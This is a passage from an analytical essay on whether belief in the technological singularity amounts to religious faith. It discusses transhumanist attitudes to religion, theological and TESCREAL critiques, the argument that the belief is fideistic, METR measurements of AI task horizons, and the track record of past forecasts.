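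Geraci accepts that robotics research does not depend on religious hope, but he thinks such hope has more influence on publicity and funding. William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a 2003 law on nanotechnology research. Geraci credits "Kurzweil and others" with a doubling of federal spending in the field, but he does not separate Kurzweil's effect from theirs.

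Some of the public attention to the singularity was sceptical. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the subject. Most of the contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible. The next year Kurzweil helped found Singularity University, a training programme at a NASA site in California, and more than 1,200 people applied for its first 40 graduate places.

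### What do believers say about religion?

Most transhumanists do not consider themselves religious. In a survey of the movement by Hughes, which Villegas cites, 62% of members described themselves as atheist or agnostic, 24% as religious or spiritual, and 11% as "other", while 4% did not know. The survey did not cover everyone who expects a singularity, and many transhumanists care more about living longer than about superintelligent machines.

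Some leading believers use religious terms. Kurzweil has written that the world needs a new religion. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects people to build godlike machines and describes faith in that project as a powerful new religion. Others find such language embarrassing. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" partly because of its millenarian associations. In 2000, Yudkowsky defined the singularity as secular and non-mystical, although he also said he was working to save everyone.

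*In Algorithms We Trust* (Schradle, 2020) points out that even de Garis and Minsky agree that the old religions made promises they could not keep, and that both expect technology to do better. Schradle prefers to call this way of thinking magic, which the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss defined as treating human actions as if they were part of the laws of nature. But this definition is so loose that it could also cover much ordinary engineering, and the label would not distinguish trying to raise the dead from trying to build a bridge.

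Organised worship of AI has been rare. The best-known case is Way of the Future, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the American tax authorities as a religious organisation. Its stated purpose was the "realization, acceptance, and worship" of a godhead based on AI. It received wide press coverage but attracted few worshippers. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and said in 2023 that he was reviving it. Christian, Mormon and Buddhist transhumanists also have associations, whose members add technology to their existing faith.

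Religious language has become common in public talk about AI. National Catholic Reporter quotes an observer who calls the heads of the four big American AI companies "modern-day prophets" with different versions of the Gospel. It also quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who says it may be strange not to relate modern technology to the Bible. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says such talk resembles early Christianity, with scientific laws in place of God. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) finds the same promises of release from a broken world and an imperfect body in current writing about AI.

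Such quotations are better evidence about rhetoric than about belief. An observer called the company heads prophets, and Geraci thinks authors such as Kurzweil use religious categories partly because these appeal to readers. Thiel's remark is more informative because he makes the biblical connection himself.

Some users go further and treat AI as a god. Bernstein reports on this for the *New York Times* in *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, which begins with the podcaster Joe Rogan's speculation about AI and the end times. Bernstein suggests that AI, like the gods of every spiritual tradition, can communicate with people. That would explain why chatbots inspire devotion when earlier computers rarely did. But people can pray to a chatbot without expecting machines to improve themselves without limit, and reports of individual cases do not show how many people pray to chatbots.

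### A rival faith or common ground?

Theologians disagree about whether to oppose these hopes or share them. In *Immanence for Transcendence*, DeLashmutt criticises the "techno-theology" of Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil. He thinks it assumes that information technology will certainly become powerful enough, that technology brings progress, and that technology deserves what the theologian Paul Tillich called ultimate concern, the kind of commitment that defines a religion.

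DeLashmutt's central objection is that a longer life is not eternal life. Christians believe that Christ defeated death by going through it, whereas an upload only postpones death. He also finds the wish to live forever self-centred and objects that it makes people living now valuable only as a step towards their successors. He admits that some Christian theology, including Teilhard's, also focuses mainly on the future.

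The objection that life extension only postpones death is a good reply to anyone who promises literal immortality, but it has little force against people who would be content with a thousand more years. The charge that wanting a longer life is selfish is weaker, since most people do not think it selfish to want a cure for cancer, and Fedorov planned to revive everyone else's ancestors as well as his own.

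Horton (2026), in *AI*, is more hostile. He writes that an influential movement among AI leaders "pillages Christian theology" and turns its story of creation, fall and redemption into an anti-Christian one. He calls the movement neo-Gnostic, after ancient sects that regarded the material world as a prison for the spirit. Moravec's view of the body is closer to Gnosticism than to the Book of Revelation, because the Gnostics also wanted to leave the body behind, while Paul expected God to transform it.

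Villegas sees more room for agreement. He argues that the real conflict between Christianity and transhumanism is over supernaturalism, meaning how far God intervenes in history. A Christian who believes that God works through natural processes could accept that human technology plays a part in salvation. Ronald Cole-Turner and other liberal theologians have also argued that the two are broadly compatible. Mormon transhumanists have a further reason to agree, since their church teaches that people can become like God.

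Transhumanists and religious believers disagree most about death. Transhumanists use the word "deathism" for any culture that makes excuses for death, and they often apply it to religions with an afterlife. They argue that people who expect to live on in heaven have less reason to fight ageing.

### The political version of the criticism

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that a group of linked ideologies motivates the race to build human-level AI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the online movement around Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future.

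Gebru and Torres trace these ideas back to eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who has children. One link is Huxley, who promoted transhumanism and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres warn that the promised utopia would serve a few people and harm many others, and they want developers to build systems for defined purposes, which engineers can test. Torres has also called belief in an age of machine intelligence a "secular religion", invented by atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that religion used to provide.

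The bundle is useful for tracing who influenced whom, but it is a poor guide to what any one of these people believes. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later helped to develop longtermism, and Yudkowsky promoted the singularity before he founded the rationalist movement. But Yudkowsky now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, while the investor Marc Andreessen called for faster progress in a 2023 manifesto and treated talk of "existential risk" as an attack on technology. Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, objected in 2023 that the label groups people like him with libertarians whose politics he has opposed for years.

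In *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026), the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns questions the argument about descent from eugenics. She writes that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century and that statistics developed alongside it, so a link to eugenics is too common to discredit AI in particular. She finds a closer connection in how both movements present themselves as successors. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wanted eugenics to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future" and take over religion's role as a moral guide. In Altman's account of an "intelligence age", earlier generations built the scaffolding for progress, and machines now carry that progress further.

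Van Geuns also thinks the term "secular religion" is more useful as a prompt for research than as an accusation. Torres grew up among evangelical Christians who expected the end of the world, then joined the New Atheists and later the believers in machine intelligence, before turning against them. Van Geuns suggests all these movements appealed to the same sense that humanity is heading somewhere better. A critic who only wants to expose a false religion may fail to ask why that idea attracts so many people.

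The science writer Adam Becker combines the religious and economic doubts in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence, immortality and cities in space as an ideology of technological salvation. In his view, this ideology reduces every problem to a technical one, promises escape from all limits, including death, and makes the growth of the billionaires' companies look like a moral duty. He argues that the science behind the plans is poor and that endless growth would eventually exhaust even the resources of space.

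His argument about motives is open to the same objection as the bundle, because the people he discusses disagree about whether superintelligence would save humanity or destroy it. A company's stake in a forecast is a good reason to check the forecast carefully, but many people who warn about superintelligence want to stop the companies from building it.

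## Is belief in the singularity held on faith, and would that make it false?

Critics often conflate the claims that belief in the singularity resembles religion, that people hold it for bad reasons, and that it is false. None of these claims follows from another. Johannes Kepler favoured a Sun-centred system partly because he saw the Sun as an image of God the Father, and he was right that the planets go round the Sun. People also believe true things for bad reasons, such as when they guess correctly. The parallels that Geraci and Noble found (section 10) therefore do not show whether believers have good evidence or whether they are right.

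### The case for calling it faith

In the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that believers in the singularity lack good evidence, but not that the belief is false. They discuss events that are unseen, remote in time and weighty, meaning that they would lead a rational person to change their beliefs and behaviour considerably. Their main examples are Christian miracles such as the resurrection of Jesus. They do not call the singularity supernatural, but they think belief in it should meet the same standards as belief in miracles. They use "singularity" to mean only the arrival within a century of machines far more intelligent than people, so their argument does not involve uploading or immortality.

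They allow three possible bases for believing in such an event.

| Basis | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rationalism | A logically valid argument in which every premise is at least probable |
| Empiricism | Direct perception of the event or being, perhaps with further deduction |
| Fideism | Little or no evidence; every argument for the belief has a premise that a rational person would not bet on |

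Nobody has seen a superintelligent machine, so believers need an argument. The chapter examines Good's, in the form that Chalmers gave it:

1. People will build AI as intelligent as themselves.
2. If they do, that AI will build AI more intelligent than people.
3. If it does, the more intelligent AI will build superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are not certain, because there is no contradiction in supposing that human minds can carry out computations that no ordinary computer can. Bringsjord and his co-authors say the premises are not evident either. They wrote that, in 2012, a sharp toddler could use language far better than any computer, and no program could turn the mathematical definition of a simple function into working code, as students do in their first programming course. They doubt that the premises are even probable, since research that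 began with Aristotle's logic had not yet produced a machine that could program as well as a mediocre novice, but they concede that this "isn't much of an argument".

Their more philosophical objection is that believers cannot explain what superhuman intelligence would be. Speed alone is not enough, because a method for playing perfect chess already exists, and nobody would be very impressed if aliens arrived with computers fast enough to use it. The three authors searched the literature for a better account and found none. They think people who predict something they cannot describe are relying on faith.

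They conclude that believers are fideists, but that this "in no way implies" that the singularity will not happen. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) were harsher in an earlier abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, where they wrote that the belief was "not to be taken seriously" unless people welcomed it as a religious view of the lowest order.

But someone can argue poorly without being a fideist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* defines fideism as the view that faith is independent of reason, or opposed to it. Kurzweil does not take that view, since he argues from trend curves. If the curves fail to support his conclusion, he has reasoned badly by a standard he shares with his critics.

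The chapter also holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, but uncertainty accumulates with each step. If each of the three steps has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 34% chance. Each step needs a probability of about 80% before the singularity is more likely than not. This makes confident belief harder to defend than the chapter suggests. However, someone who puts the chance at one in three does not believe that a singularity will happen and needs no faith to hold that opinion. They may still have good reason to prepare for one.

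### Vinge and Anissimov reply

Vinge agrees in his printed reply that pure rationalism cannot support a forecast of the singularity, but says pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with experiments designed to prove their ideas wrong. Technology forecasters can rarely run such experiments, so they have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs that one is coming true. Vinge does not mind if some entrepreneurs act on faith, because he says that without them there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

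Vinge answers the question about superhuman intelligence with a minimum definition, which he calls "weak superhumanity". A weakly superhuman machine can pass for a person in conversation and runs much faster than a human brain. At a hundred times human speed, it would do a century of thinking in a year. The chess-playing aliens are a poor comparison because their computers do only one thing. He expects superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed and leaves that part vague, but his minimum is clear enough to make the forecast meaningful.

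In the other reply, the futurist Michael Anissimov attacks the suggestion that human minds might be more powerful than any computer, which he says has little support in cognitive science. He thinks it comes from human exceptionalism, the intuition that people have something special that no machine could have. He also thinks that those who share this intuition look for arguments afterwards. Critics make much the same charge against believers in the singularity.

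Anissimov is right that a mere possibility does not create reasonable doubt. The thought experiment about human minds shows only that the premises are uncertain, as are those of almost every forecast. But his reply deals only with whether people can build human-level AI. Even if the brain is a computer, it does not follow that machines could keep designing better machines until they reached superintelligence.

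### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin. A critic commits it by arguing that there will be no intelligence explosion because the idea grew out of Christian hopes. Proudfoot avoids it by conceding that a belief may comfort people who fear death and still be true (section 9).

The origin of a belief does affect how much other people should learn from it. If $S$ is the claim that a singularity is coming and $B$ is the fact that some engineer believes it, the odds of $S$ change as follows:

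$$\frac{P(S \mid B)}{P(\text{not } S \mid B)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(B \mid S)}{P(B \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Suppose a listener puts the chance of a singularity at 10%. If the engineer is three times as likely to expect one when it is coming as when it is not, the listener should raise the estimate to 25%. But if the engineer would expect one in either case, perhaps because he longs for immortality or his company needs investors, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should not fall below 10%, because a belief that someone would hold regardless of the evidence does not make the thing believed any less likely.

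Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone holds a belief in this way. *Scaling the 'Brick Wall'*, a chapter on religious disagreement, connects beliefs that the evidence leaves open with beliefs that depend on the believer's own traits. One warning sign is a forecast that never changes. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* reports that Kurzweil was even more confident in 2024 of the prediction he made in 2005. He may be ignoring contrary evidence, or he may think progress is on schedule.

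In his 2005 book, Kurzweil responded to the charge that belief in the singularity is religious. He accepted that his expectations resemble religious ones, but said he had started studying trends to time his inventions, not to find a substitute for faith. That is a fair reply to critics who speculate about his motives, but it doesn't show that the trends will continue. Whether a forecast is true doesn't depend on whether its origin was practical or religious.

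Kurzweil's other answers have been less direct. When an interviewer in a documentary about his life asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call him "routinely coy" about the subject. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow began an interview with him, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, by admitting that he could not tell whether belief in the singularity was technical or spiritual. It has elements of both, and critics can accept either part without the other. A writer in the Human Life Review, for example, considers it plainly true that machines are getting faster and smarter, but rejects the singularity that Kurzweil infers from it.

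Eden objects to religious labels such as "cultish" and "apocalyptic" because, he says, they give the public the impression that experts doubt whether the subject matters at all. Supporters of AI use ridicule too, and he mentions an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden also says critics often attack the plots of films about murderous robots instead of the serious accounts.

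His complaint is justified where a label replaces an argument, but it does not apply to Bringsjord and his co-authors, who set out their premises so that others could dispute them, in a book that Eden helped to edit. Eden overstates the case when he suggests that experts largely agree on when human-level AI will arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that most respondents to the surveys Bostrom used for such dates came from conferences run by the pollsters. The response rate in the more recent survey was 31%, and people who expect human-level AI were probably more willing to answer.

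### What can now be measured?

Vinge's advice to watch for signs is easier to follow than it was in 2012. METR's tests, which mostly cover software, measure an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026.

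| Model | Release | Horizon at 50% success (95% interval) | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

In May 2026, METR put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

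Measured growth depends on the success rate chosen. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 2.4-fold at 50% success but only 1.4-fold at 80%, and the 80% rate is closer to what an employer needs before leaving a system unsupervised. The estimates also depend on the tasks and testing methods. When METR revised both in January 2026, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

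Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further problem using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart does not mean that AI overcomes equal amounts of difficulty in equal times.

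In November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI is weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

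In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks. The length of real-world tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers.

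Even with these limits, the measurements undermine much of the 2012 case against human-level AI. Computers can now do beginners' programming exercises, and AI writes most of the code at Anthropic (section 5). Given this evidence, a reasonable person can now consider human-level AI probable, although the weakness in judgement shows that it has not arrived. This does not mean that people who were sure of it in 2012 had good evidence.

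There is also some evidence on whether AI can help build better AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved their test scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says human researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers the figure very uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

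Nobody can yet measure whether machines more intelligent than people would go on to build superintelligence, because no such machines exist. The time horizons cannot show whether the economy would grow explosively, and no test of ability could show whether people would survive uploading (section 9).

### Whose forecasts have held up?

Forecasters on both sides have been wrong. Bringsjord and his co-authors list several dates other writers gave for the singularity, and Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* quotes Vinge's claim that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Among the sceptics, Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) said it took considerable delusion to believe that "even mildly human-like AI" was approaching.

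| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Turing (1950): machines match people in conversation by 2000 | They did not |
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | None was built |
| Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | No superhuman intelligence by then; his outer limit of 2030 has not passed |
| Yudkowsky (1996): a singularity in 2021 | It did not happen |
| Modis (2005): internet use levels off at about 72% | About 92% in the United States by 2025 |
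| Bringsjord and co-authors (2012): human-level AI looks highly unlikely | Undecided, but AI has overtaken their main examples |
| Raw Story (2018): no mildly human-like AI in prospect | ChatGPT appeared four and a half years later |

Believers have mostly named dates that were too early, which is a good reason to distrust the next date. Sceptics have tended to treat the limits of machines at the time as permanent. The table contains only well-known examples, so it cannot show which side is more accurate. Modis said that his internet forecast was notional and that new data could easily change the curve.

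The same problem affects judgements of Kurzweil's record. The New Republic's headline says machines are proving him right, "sort of", but scoring him fairly would require a complete list of his dated predictions and judging rules fixed in advance. He expects human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, so one important test is close, and his supporters and critics could agree now on what would count as human-level AI.

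Cautious forecasts by people close to the research may also have been too low. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR's own team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's progress substantially. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate is about 2 times, though the bottom of its range, 1.3 to 3, matches the top of Greenblatt's. According to the post, the report led many people to expect faster progress. Changing a forecast in response to new data is the opposite of fideism, provided people would also change it if progress were slower than expected.

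### A dispute about history?

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, argue that the two sides disagree more about the history of technology than about the technology itself. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Vinge and Kurzweil hold the strong version of this view, that the transformation is inevitable, while Bostrom considers it likely. Sceptics also differ. Modis draws long-term curves, as Kurzweil does, but with a different shape, while the philosopher Margaret Boden doubts the value of such long-term thinking.

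In their analysis, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions:

- Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and would people recognise it?
- How far ahead, and from how much history, can anyone sensibly forecast technology?
- Will new ideas overcome bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear?

Strong transformationalists have to be certain of favourable answers to all three. Fisher and Severini conclude that such certainty relies on "a sort of faith in technology" more than on science.

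The growth record supports part of Fisher and Severini's argument. World output has accelerated over ten thousand years, but output per head in the richest countries has grown steadily for about 150 years (section 3). Knowing how a language model works does not show which period is the better guide to future growth. But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say the answers cannot be scientific. Whether ideas outrun bottlenecks depends partly on the returns to research, which economists can estimate, though not yet precisely. They also cite the fall in research productivity as evidence against a singularity, but progress can accelerate while research productivity falls (section 5).

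They make a similar criticism of the sceptics. Modis treats the S-curve as a natural law, which works for the share of people who use the internet, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Technology as a whole has no obvious maximum, so the curve's ceiling is an assumption. The same criticism could apply to forecasts in which growth stays normal only because the forecaster assumed a constant rate of technical progress (section 2).

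The two assumptions do not have equal support, however. Nobody has observed explosive growth in the world economy, which is a good reason to expect fairly normal growth over the next few years. It is a weaker reason to expect such growth for a century, because the record comes entirely from economies in which people did most of the thinking.

Belief in the singularity also differs from belief in a comet because it can help cause the predicted event. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do anything to be the first to build superintelligent machines. Fisher and Severini add that companies and governments that consider human-level AI inevitable will race to build it, and that this race could be a large part of why it arrives. Faith can therefore make the singularity more likely by attracting money and effort, but it cannot raise the returns to research or remove a physical limit.
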